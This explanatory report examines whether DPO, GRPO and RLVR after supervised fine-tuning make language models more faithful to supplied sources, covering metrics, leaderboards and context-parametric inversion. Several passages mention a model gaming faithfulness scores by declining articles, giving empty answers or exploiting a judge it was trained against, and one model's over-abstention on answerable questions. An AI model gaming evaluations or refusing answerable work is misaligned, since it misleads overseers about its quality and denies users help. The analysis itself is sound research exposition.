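# Does Further Training After Supervised Fine-Tuning Make Language Models More Faithful to Their Sources?

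## What do faithfulness, grounded generation and later training stages mean?

Grounded generation is the task of writing an answer, a summary or a dialogue turn from source text supplied in the prompt. Examples include summarizing a contract and answering a search query from retrieved pages. Language models do this fluently, but they sometimes add information that isn't in the source or change information that is. An output is faithful when the source supports everything it states. Most models learn to act as assistants through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains them to reproduce example answers, and many are then trained further on preferences or rewards. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether this further training makes models more faithful than they were after SFT, partly because "faithful" and "after SFT" each have more than one meaning.

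### One passage, four answers

Suppose the prompt contains this text, labelled Passage A:

> The Forth Bridge opened on 4 March 1890. It carries trains across the Firth of Forth.

The user asks what the Forth Bridge is and when it opened. A model might give any of these answers:

| Answer | Does Passage A support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| A railway bridge over the Firth of Forth that opened in 1890. | Yes | Yes |
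| A railway bridge that opened on 3 April 1890. | No, it contradicts the date | No |
| A railway bridge by John Fowler and Benjamin Baker that opened in 1890. | Not the designers' names | Yes |
| A bridge for trains and cars that opened in 1890 (Passage A). | Not the cars | No |

The standard terms for these failures come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). The scrambled date is an intrinsic hallucination, which misrepresents material from the source. The designers' names are an extrinsic hallucination, because nobody could infer them from the passage. Paraphrase and inference are allowed, so "railway bridge" is fine even though the phrase isn't in the passage.

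Factuality is agreement with the real world. The answer that names Fowler and Baker is factual but unfaithful. If Passage A misprinted the year as 1980, the answer 1980 would be faithful but not factual. When a source contradicts what the model remembers from training (its parametric knowledge), the case is called a knowledge conflict, and faithfulness and factuality can require different answers. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on factual questions in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*. With no source, it got 96.3% right. With a source that contradicted the common facts, it gave the source's answer only 47.5% of the time.

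Researchers disagree about whether a true addition counts as a fault. Maynez and colleagues would accept one that improves the summary. That seems lenient given their own data, in which human annotators found hallucinations in more than 70% of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. Those summaries came from 2020 systems, and a model that knows more will presumably add fewer falsehoods. Still, a reader who has only the source cannot tell which additions are true. *Dial HEALTHDIAL for Advice* (2026), which presents a dataset of spoken health dialogues, is stricter and discourages any content that cannot be verified against the knowledge base.

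The error in the answer about cars is easy to miss because the answer cites the right passage. Passage A exists, is on topic and gives the opening date, but it does not support the whole answer. Citation accuracy measures whether a citation points to the right passage, while support requires that passage to contain the claim. A system can therefore score perfectly on citation accuracy while inventing half its content.

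*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also covers sources that do not answer the question. It defines a faithful model as one that answers when the evidence suffices and abstains when it does not. Answering without evidence is over-answering, and declining despite adequate evidence is over-abstention. Most of the 39 models tested leaned towards over-answering, but Olmo-3-7B-Instruct leaned towards over-abstention, declining 48% of the questions that its source could answer.

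A separate literature, which includes *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), calls a model's written reasoning "faithful" if it reflects the computation that produced the model's answer. This report does not use the word in that sense.

### What each stage optimises

SFT needs prompts paired with example answers. Write $x$ for the prompt (in grounded generation, the source and the question together), $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the example answer as a string of $T$ tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model, whose parameters $\theta$ determine the probability of each possible next token. The loss is

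$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Training averages this over the dataset. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token of the example in turn, and no term in it refers to support by the source. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for faithful reasoning over a supplied context, trains this way on annotated reasoning steps, so any lesson about faithfulness has to come through the examples.

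Later stages use a signal about whole answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people (or a model standing in for them) compare pairs of answers, and a reward model $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$ learns to score the preferred one higher. The language model then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

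The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average reward over answers that the model samples. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the checkpoint from which the stage began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference, and the coefficient $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without that penalty, the model can drift towards odd text that the reward model scores too highly.

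Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. For the policy that maximises the expression above, the reward of an answer equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That extra term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from the reward of another answer to the same prompt. With $y^+$ for the preferred answer, $y^-$ for the rejected one and $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of pairs, the loss becomes

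$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y^+, y^-) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It falls as the gap between the two answers widens. Only the gap matters: the loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected one loses probability faster.

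Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, goes back to sampling. For each prompt the model writes $G$ answers, a scorer gives answer $i$ the reward $R_i$, and the advantage of that answer is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

with std for the standard deviation. Say the model writes eight answers, and two of them earn a reward of 1 for being faithful while six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the faithful answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, with a cap on the size of each step and usually the same KL penalty as before. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group teaches nothing. For that reason *Reasoning Curriculum*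 (2025), which trains on mathematics, keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

### Why a later stage might help

SFT trains the model on good answers but never shows it an unsupported answer marked as bad. Raising the probability of "4 March" does lower that of "3 April", since probabilities sum to one, but it lowers the probability of harmless alternatives such as "March 4th" in the same way. The loss does not distinguish a different wording from a different fact. Maynez and colleagues similarly argued that training summarisation systems on word-by-word likelihood does not necessarily reward faithfulness, and that a text can contradict its source and still have a fairly high likelihood.

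A DPO pair can focus training on a specific error. If the two answers are identical up to a date that only one gets right, the tokens before the date cancel out of the loss, which then depends mostly on the choice between the right date and the wrong one. GRPO's advantage is that it scores the model's own answers and so acts on the mistakes that model makes. DPO shares this advantage only when its pairs include the model's own outputs.

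Both arguments assume that the preference or reward reflects how well the source supports the answer. A judge who prefers the Fowler and Baker answer because it is more informative will train the model to add things. The model must also already produce the wanted behaviour sometimes, or there is nothing to reinforce. *MEMENTO* (2026) illustrates this with another task, in which agents learn to compact their own long contexts. Without prior SFT, reinforcement learning almost eliminated the use of compaction within 20 steps. SFT did not itself raise accuracy, but it made the agent compact more than four times as often, and reinforcement learning could then prune and improve this behaviour. The combination beat SFT alone by 23.9 points and reinforcement learning alone by 8.8. Whether the same holds for support by a source is an empirical question.

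### Two meanings of "after SFT"

"After SFT" can describe a sequence, in which a model goes through SFT on a task and DPO or GRPO then continues from the resulting checkpoint. It can also describe parallel runs, in which researchers start from a model that its maker has already instruction-tuned and train one copy with SFT, another with DPO and a third with GRPO. In parallel runs, DPO and GRPO follow the maker's general-purpose SFT, not the task-specific SFT that the study compares them with.

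The best-documented public training sequences come from the Allen Institute for AI. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes one that starts from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models. The team ran SFT on about 939,000 prompts, then a variant of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer. The DPO stage used about 271,000 pairs for the model with 8 billion parameters (8B) and 334,000 for the 70B model. To make each pair, the team collected four responses to a prompt from different models and had GPT-4o rate them for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average rating became the preferred answer, and a lower-rated one became the rejected answer. Faithfulness to a supplied source is not among the four criteria, though the truthfulness rating may partly reflect it.

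The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which keeps the KL-regularised objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. An answer receives a reward of 10 if it passes and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts covered school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints, such as a set number of paragraphs. Training used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO needs a separate model to estimate the baseline, while GRPO uses the group average.

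Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, applied the same three stages to their own pretrained models, with PPO for the 7B and 13B versions and GRPO for the 1B and 32B. Both teams published scores after every stage. Their test suites include one benchmark close to grounded generation, DROP, in which the model answers questions about a paragraph in the prompt. Many of the questions require counting or arithmetic.

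| Model | Suite average after SFT / DPO / RLVR | DROP after SFT / DPO / RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 60.6 / 64.7 / 65.1 | 61.3 / 62.5 / 62.6 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 72.6 / 76.2 / 76.2 | 77.2 / 74.1 / 74.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 51.4 / 55.9 / 56.5 | 59.6 / 60.2 / 60.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 56.6 / 62.0 / 63.4 | 71.3 / 71.5 / 71.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 61.7 / 68.8 / 68.8 | 77.2 / 77.5 / 78.0 |

From SFT to the final model, the average rises by 3.6 to 7.1 points, while the change in DROP ranges from −2.9 to +1.3. This is weak evidence about faithfulness, because DROP checks whether an answer is right, not whether the source supports it, and differences of under a point between single models mean little. The results do suggest that a general-purpose later stage mostly improves what it targets. Chat quality and mathematics account for much of the rise in the averages, and Tülu 3 8B went from 46.8 to 55.0 on TruthfulQA,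 which tests factuality without providing a source.

The order of stages is a convention, and some models depart from it. Apertus 1.5 puts reinforcement learning before DPO, according to *Represented but misread* (2026), and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes "RL-Zero" models in the Olmo 3 family that skip SFT. Outsiders can study a real sequence when its intermediate checkpoints are released. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) tracked how Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models used supplied context through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Sequences built for a single grounded task are rarer. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) describes one in which translation training and two rounds of SFT on dialogue with citations come before GRPO, whose reward covers citation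 accuracy and factual consistency.

Much of the published evidence on faithfulness comes from parallel runs. In the clearest example, *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained nine copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, five with variants of GRPO, three with SFT and one with DPO. They call this instruction-tuned checkpoint the "base" model. The data and the amount of training differ along with the objective (1,500 examples for SFT, 4,500 pairs for DPO), and they say they are comparing whole recipes. Si and colleagues also start both their GRPO runs and their SFT baselines from instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models.

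If GRPO beats SFT in such a study, GRPO was the better choice from that starting checkpoint. The result doesn't show whether GRPO would have added anything to the copy that had just been through SFT. Testing that requires different controls. The model's maker had also already tuned the starting checkpoint, and that tuning may have included preference training or reinforcement learning. Outsiders usually cannot check. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that none of the top 50 models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard had released its post-training data.

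## How is faithfulness to a source measured?

Any finding that a training stage made a model more faithful depends on a score, and researchers compute that score in very different ways. Two measures can give conflicting scores to the same answer, and some popular measures barely change when an answer contains the errors that matter. Passage A from the previous section (the Forth Bridge opened on 4 March 1890 and carries trains across the Firth of Forth) illustrates most of these problems.

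### Word overlap

ROUGE, the traditional measure for summaries, counts the words that an output shares with a reference summary, usually one written by a person. ROUGE-1 uses single words, ROUGE-2 uses pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Precision is the share of the output's words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the output, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

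If the reference is "The Forth Bridge is a railway bridge that opened on 4 March 1890", an output that changes only the date to 3 April 1890 shares 11 of 13 words and gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.85. The output "It is a rail crossing whose opening day was 4 March 1890" is entirely faithful but shares only five words and gets 0.40.

In a real example from Maynez and colleagues, a BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary wrongly called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and said he had been elected mayor. The summary still scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1 (here on a scale of 0 to 100), well above the system's average of 30.0 over 500 articles.

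ROUGE also compares the output with a reference summary instead of the source. The journalist's reference summary for that article mentions 2016, a year that the article does not contain, so adding the unsupported year increases a system's overlap. BERTScore, a later measure, compares learned word representations instead of requiring exact matches. This helps with paraphrase, but BERTScore still compares the output with a reference, and it can give credit for a wrong month because "March" and "April" have similar representations.

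### Entailment

Natural language inference (NLI) can measure faithfulness without the reference. A classifier takes the source as its premise and the output as its hypothesis, and returns the probabilities that the source entails the output, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The faithfulness score is usually the probability of entailment. A good classifier should label the wrong date a contradiction and the designers' names neutral, so these two labels correspond fairly well to intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment correlated with human judgements of faithfulness better than ROUGE or BERTScore did.

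NLI classifiers handle long sources poorly because they mostly learn from pairs of short sentences. Developers therefore often cut a long source into sentences and look for the one that best supports each sentence of the output. This method fails even on Passage A, where no single sentence entails "a railway bridge over the Firth of Forth that opened in 1890", because the date is in the first sentence and the trains are in the second.

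Vectara, a company that sells retrieval and hallucination-detection software, uses a related classifier called HHEM for its public leaderboard. HHEM gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. A single label per summary is easy to report, but it treats a summary with one error the same as one with ten, and a long summary has more chances to contain an error than a short one.

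### Checking claim by claim

A finer method splits the output into separate claims, checks each against the source and reports the fraction that the source supports. "A bridge for trains and cars that opened in 1890" contains four claims: it is a bridge, it carries trains, it carries cars, and it opened in 1890. Passage A supports three of them, so the score is 0.75, whereas a method that judges the whole answer at once would fail it.

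The score depends on both the number of claims in the answer and how the splitter separates them. If the model adds three trivial claims that the passage supports, six of seven claims are supported and the score rises to 0.86, even though the answer still includes the invented cars. Splitting can also make a claim unclear, for example when "it opened in 1890" is separated from the sentence that identifies "it".

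Question-answering checks also test individual facts. One model writes questions about the output, such as "When did the bridge open?" A second model answers each question twice, once from the output and once from the source, and the score is the share of matching answers. The wrong date produces a mismatch, with 3 April from the output and 4 March from the source. But the check covers only the facts the first model's questions address, and it can treat "4 March" and "March 4th" as different answers. It also needs the second model to return "no answer" when the source doesn't contain one. If that model learned in training that Fowler and Baker designed the Forth Bridge, it may give their names when answering from Passage A, which doesn't mention them, and the unsupported names in the output will be counted as a match.

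### Language-model judges

Many recent benchmarks use a large language model to judge whether an output is faithful to its source. The judge can read a long document and combine facts from different parts of it. It can also explain its verdict, which makes errors easier to find.

The best-known example is FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) launched with 1,719 examples and three judge models. The judges first reject any answer that does not address the user's request, then check whether the document fully supports the rest. The benchmark combines their verdicts because a judge may give higher scores to models from its own family, a risk the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also notes.

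Averaging over judges does not remove an error that they share. They may all know that Fowler and Baker designed the bridge, and may accept the names for that reason. Scores also change when the judges change. In December 2024 the top model on FACTS Grounding scored 83.6%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version with judges it describes as significantly improved, and the best score on that version was 74.2%. The models were newer and presumably no worse, so the drop probably reflects the test.

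*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues at Vectara, describes FaithJudge, a judge whose prompt includes examples of hallucinations that human annotators have marked. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a system first searches for passages and then writes from them.) The team built FaithJudge because of the limitations of existing detectors such as HHEM. It covers summaries, question answering and text written from structured data. Because people have to annotate the examples first, FaithJudge is harder to extend to new material than a judge that needs only instructions.

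### Citation precision and recall

When a model cites its sources, evaluators can score the citations separately. Citation recall is the share of sentences in the output that are fully supported by the passages they cite. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to this full support.

Suppose an answer about a bridge has three sentences. The first gives the opening date and cites Passage A, which supports it. The second says the bridge carries cars and also cites Passage A, which doesn't support that claim. The third correctly says the bridge carries trains, citing Passage A, which supports it, and Passage B, which is irrelevant. Two of the three sentences are fully supported, so recall is 0.67. Two of the four citations support their sentences, so precision is 0.50.

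Some studies use the same two words for mere citation accuracy, which they measure by comparing the passages a model cites with a list of the correct ones. Gupta and Gupta trained one of their GRPO variants with a reward of this kind. Even the stricter version is subject to the errors of the NLI classifier or judge used to determine what counts as support.

### How far do automatic scores agree with people?

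Researchers check the other measures against human annotation, which takes a lot of work. Maynez and colleagues used annotators fluent in English, who completed two pilot studies before the main task. The annotators then marked every unsupported span in a summary and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. They were told to ignore the summary's general quality. Three people judged each of 2,500 article-summary pairs. The team sampled 500 articles because annotating the full test set of 11,334 was too expensive.

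Human annotation is prohibitively expensive at the scale of current leaderboards. Vectara's test has 7,731 articles, so using three annotators per summary for 25 models would require about 580,000 judgements. People also disagree about what follows from a text. Nearly everyone would accept that a bridge that "carries trains" is a "railway bridge", but many inferences in a legal or medical document are less clear.

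Cheng and colleagues published detailed figures on how well their automatic judge agrees with people for the part of their suite that covers questions about images. The judge works from a list of facts that a person wrote for each image, so the figures do not transfer directly to documents, but the task is similar. The judge checks whether an answer includes the essential facts. The share it found had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the share that people found, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. The judge also checks for contradictions. It flagged 78.3% of the cases in which people had found one and passed 82.3% of those in which they had not. When it flagged a contradiction, people agreed 63.4% of the time.

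Those numbers look respectable, but they have a large effect on a reported rate. If a model's true rate of contradictions is $p$, this judge will report

$$0.783\,p + 0.177\,(1 - p)$$

where 0.177 is the share of clean answers that it wrongly flags. A model that never contradicts anything would show a rate of about 18%. Two models with true rates of 10% and 20% would show 23.8% and 29.8%, so a gap of ten points shrinks to six. The order survives only if the judge makes the same errors on both models. That assumption is weakest when one of them trained against the judge, and for that reason a careful training study also uses a second evaluator that supplied none of the reward.

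Detectors can also miss most of the errors. Wizwand's March 2026 results table, *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, covers a version of RAGTruth, a dataset of retrieval-based answers in which people have marked the hallucinations.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara | 100 | 26.9 | 42.4 |
| MetaQA | 94.1 | 21.6 | 35.2 |
| Lettuce | 92.1 | 23.3 | 37.1 |
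| RT4CHART | 84.5 | 71.8 | 77.6 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 84.3 | 14.3 | 24.4 |

Wizwand only aggregates results, so the table is less reliable than a full paper, and the detectors may not have run in their best settings. If its figures are right, four of the five detectors almost never raise a false alarm but miss about three quarters or more of the bad answers. If 20% of a model's answers contained a hallucination, the first detector would flag about 5% of all answers. This is a serious problem for measuring progress, because training could remove only the kind of error the detector catches.

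A detector's measured accuracy also depends on the test cases. Vectara lists FaithBench, RAGTruth and TofuEval among the datasets that have broadened the field since its first leaderboard. Some human-labelled sets concentrate on outputs about which detectors disagree, because obvious hallucinations are easy to catch automatically and annotators' time is expensive. A detector will score much lower on these hard cases than on ordinary outputs, so a single accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of set was used.

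### Knowledge-conflict tests

All the measures described so far are hard to interpret when the model can answer without the source. If a model answers that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890, the date may come from Passage A or from its training data. Conflict tests remove this ambiguity by giving the model a passage that contradicts what it learned in training.

Gupta and Gupta run such a test in two passes on CounterFact, a set of facts with false alternatives. In the first pass, the model answers without a passage. The items it gets right form the "known set" (1,089 items for the smallest model), because a passage cannot conflict with a fact the model does not know. In the second pass, the model sees a passage with the false alternative, and the researchers record whether its answer contains the passage's version or the remembered one. They compute the known set once, from the starting checkpoint,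 and reuse it for every trained copy so that all copies are tested on the same items.

They repeat the comparison on two other tests. ConFiQA also gives the model passages with altered facts and takes free-form answers. It has separate parts for simple questions, multi-step reasoning questions, and passages with several conflicts. The version of FaithEval they use is multiple choice. The change of format is useful because a model can learn to follow the source in one style of prompt but not in another.

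The headline number is the update rate:

$$\text{update rate} = \frac{\text{follow-context}}{\text{follow-context} + \text{follow-memory}}$$

The measure leaves out answers that match neither version. This can be misleading, as in an example with ten invented items and a model before and after two different training recipes, P and Q.

| Model | Follows context | Follows memory | Undecided | Update rate | Share of all ten |
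|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 0.40 |
| After recipe P | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.40 |
| After recipe Q | 7 | 3 | 0 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 0.70 |

Recipe P raises the update rate by 30 points, but the model follows the passage on no more items than before. The rate rises only because the model stops giving three of its remembered answers, possibly refusing or rambling instead. Recipe Q makes the model follow the passage on three more items, yet its update rate is lower than P's.

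The distortion is also large in practice. When Gupta and Gupta intervened on a model's internal activity, both the known set and the number of decided answers could shift, and in one case the resulting bias changed the estimated effect by a factor of four. For those runs, they fix the denominator in advance by dividing the number of answers that contain only the passage's version by the full known set, and they report the undecided share separately. The same reporting would help in ordinary comparisons between training recipes. One of their fine-tuned models had an update rate of 0.904 on ConFiQA, but that rate is based on just 47 of 52 decided items, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.79 to 0.96.

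Conflict tests are also narrow, since they cover only short facts that can be checked by matching a string. A model that always repeats the passage's version would pass, but it could still invent details when summarising a ten-page report. It is also odd to reward a model for repeating falsehoods. The usual defence is that a user who supplies a document generally wants answers from it, and that the model's memory is sometimes out of date. That seems right for a contract or a company handbook, but less so for a page that a search engine happened to return.

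### Did the source cause the answer?

A correct citation marker shows that the model picked the right passage to cite, but not that it used the passage to write the answer. For example, a model could write "1890" from memory and then cite Passage A because the passage is obviously on the topic. The answer would still be faithful by the usual definition, and the citation would be correct.

Researchers can directly test whether a model's answer depends on its source by changing the source and running the model again. They can remove the passage, swap it for an unrelated one, or alter the relevant fact. If they change the date in Passage A from 1890 to 1895 and the model still answers 1890, citing Passage A, it did not take the answer from that passage. When the model can answer from its training, altering the fact is more informative than removing the passage, because removal would leave the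 answer unchanged whether or not the model had used the passage.

A graded version compares probabilities. For a question $q$, a source $c$ and an answer $a$, the quantity

$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid q, c) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q)$$

measures how much the source raises the probability of the answer. Gupta and Gupta use this difference as a reward in one of their GRPO variants. If the model gives "1890" a probability of 0.9 with the passage and 0.6 without it, the difference is 0.41. For a fact that the model did not know, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, it is 4.5.

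These tests measure whether a source affected an answer, while the earlier ones measure whether it supports the answer. A source can cause an unsupported answer. For example, Passage A might lead a model to associate the bridge with road bridges and add the cars, which would make the difference for "trains and cars" positive. A source can also fully support an answer without affecting it. If two retrieved passages both give the opening date, removing either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that the model used neither. It is safer to also test the effect of removing both together.

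### Saying little, and copying

An empty answer contains no unsupported claims, so a model can get a nearly perfect faithfulness score and still be useless if it refuses every difficult request or replies to every document with one safe sentence. A faithfulness score should therefore be reported with other measures.

The first is completeness. In their image benchmark, Cheng and colleagues have people list the essential facts for each question, and an answer counts as accurate only if it covers those facts and contradicts nothing. One example asks for a description of a mural. The answer covers all four essential facts but puts the artist's signature in white text inside the mural, when the name appears in black text below it, so the answer fails. The two requirements also rank models differently:

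| Model | No contradiction (%) | Coverage (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8 | 67.7 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 68.4 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5 | 64.7 | 59.9 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.1 | 58.8 | 41.5 |
| Grok 4 | 32.0 | 57.8 | 25.7 |

Of these five models, GPT-5 mini contradicts the facts least often, so it would rank first on the no-contradiction score alone. But it covers fewer of the facts than GPT-5 or either Gemini model.

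The answer rate also matters, because Vectara computes its hallucination rate only over the articles that a model summarises. It publishes the answer rate and the average summary length next to the hallucination rate, and its chart of the best 25 models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time. That rule is sensible, but a model can still lower its hallucination rate by declining some articles. If a model summarises 100 articles and hallucinates in 10 of them, its hallucination rate is 10%. If it had declined 5 of those 10, its hallucination rate would be 5.3%, and its answer rate of 95% would still meet the threshold.

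A sentence copied from the source will pass every measure of support. "The Forth Bridge opened on 4 March 1890", for example, is word for word from Passage A. A simple check for copying is the share of four-word sequences in the output that also occur in the source. That share is five out of five for the copied sentence and zero out of nine for "It is a rail crossing whose opening day was 4 March 1890". Both sentences are faithful, but only the second shows that the model can put the source into its own words. Maynez and colleagues chose one-sentence summaries of news articles partly because copying a sentence from the article does not work well for such short summaries. On longer summaries, a training recipe that raises faithfulness may have taught the model to copy more, and nobody will notice unless the researchers report how much it copies. Copying isn't always bad, since a lawyer may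 well prefer the contract's exact words.

### What the leaderboards show

The second version of FACTS Grounding appeared in December 2025 as one of four tests in Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). The others cover questions from memory, web search and images. Part of each test is public and part is private, and Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts data-science competitions, keeps the private part and runs the models. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers. The launch results for the grounding test and for the memory test (called Parametric) included these:

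| Model | Grounding (%) | Parametric (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 ± 2.0 | 63.2 ± 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 ± 2.1 | 30.7 ± 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 ± 2.1 | 76.4 ± 1.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 ± 3.3 | 30.6 ± 2.0 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 ± 2.3 | 58.6 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 ± 2.3 | 43.2 ± 2.1 |
| o3 | 36.2 ± 2.2 | 57.1 ± 2.1 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 ± 3.0 | 20.5 ± 1.7 |

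The margins are 95% confidence intervals. More knowledge clearly does not make a model more faithful. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions answered from memory but 5 points lower on grounding, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched GPT-5 on grounding with far less knowledge.

Vectara relaunched its own leaderboard at about the same time, because the best models had similar scores on the old one. The new test has over 7,700 articles instead of 1,000, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara prompts each model to use only the given passage, not to infer anything, and to keep the summary under a fifth of the original's length. According to Vectara, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led at launch with a hallucination rate of 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and ranked outside the top 25, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1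 were all above 10%. Rates rose with the length and complexity of the article.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are near the top of one leaderboard and well down the other. With this many articles, sampling error on a rate of 10% is under one point, so chance cannot explain the disagreement. FACTS tests long answers to varied requests and scores them with a set of language-model judges, while Vectara tests short summaries and scores them with HHEM. Vectara's ban on inference is also stricter than the usual definition of faithfulness, which allows whatever follows from the source. A model that draws a sound conclusion could therefore break Vectara's rule and still satisfy the FACTS judges. Both sets of figures are now about a year old, and newer models have replaced many of those listed.

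These tables compare finished models, so they cannot isolate the effect of one training stage. The models differ in size, pretraining data, fine-tuning examples, preference data, rewards and default settings, and their makers publish little about any of these. The models above 10% in Vectara's results are mostly ones that reason at length before answering, and the low grounding scores of o3 and o4-mini seem to fit that pattern, but the reinforcement learning that taught them to reason this way may not be the cause. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5 on grounding, and outsiders cannot tell whether the cause was a new reward, new example answers, a change in the length of its replies, or more answers that failed the judges' first check. To attribute a change to one stage, a researcher needs the checkpoints from just before and just after it, tested with the same prompts and scorer.

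## What does supervised fine-tuning itself do to faithfulness?

If SFT made the model less faithful, a later stage such as DPO or GRPO can raise the score just by repairing that damage. Comparing the result only with the finished SFT checkpoint doesn't show whether the model is more faithful than it was before SFT. SFT increased hallucinations in clinical summaries, but in cited dialogue it reached a hallucination score of zero. Its effect seems to depend a lot on how often the fine-tuning examples require their source.

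### A rise and then a fall

Most studies test a model only after SFT has finished, but Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tested theirs every 50 steps during training. They fine-tuned three pretrained models (Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) on three general instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca), and measured how often each model followed a prompt that contradicted its memory. One test used biographies with swapped names. Another used passages about invented events, such as the Afghan government moving its capital to Herat. A third required the model to end a famous quotation with the wrong word, such as "absence makes the heart grow heavy".

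For Llama2-7B on TULU, context reliance rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%. On the invented events alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% and then gradually declined. The other models and datasets followed the same pattern, which Goyal and colleagues call context-parametric inversion. Context reliance often peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data, while the average score on standard benchmarks kept rising. Telling the model to answer only from the context did not prevent the drop.

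Llama2-7B's faithfulness rose from 30% before SFT to 60% partway through, then fell to 35% by the end. Comparing only the pretrained and finished SFT models would suggest that SFT had helped slightly. If DPO then raised the figure to 55%, preference training would appear to have added 20 points, even though the model would still be below the 60% it had reached during SFT.

### Why known answers teach reliance on memory

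One possible explanation is that SFT adds facts to the model's memory that compete with the test passages. About 5% of Alpaca's examples mention countries or their capitals, but removing them did not prevent the drop on a test about altered capitals. Another possible explanation is that too few examples include a source. But when Goyal and colleagues kept only the roughly 30% of Alpaca examples that do, reliance on the source still rose and fell. It fell even during training on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset whose passages contain the answers word for word.

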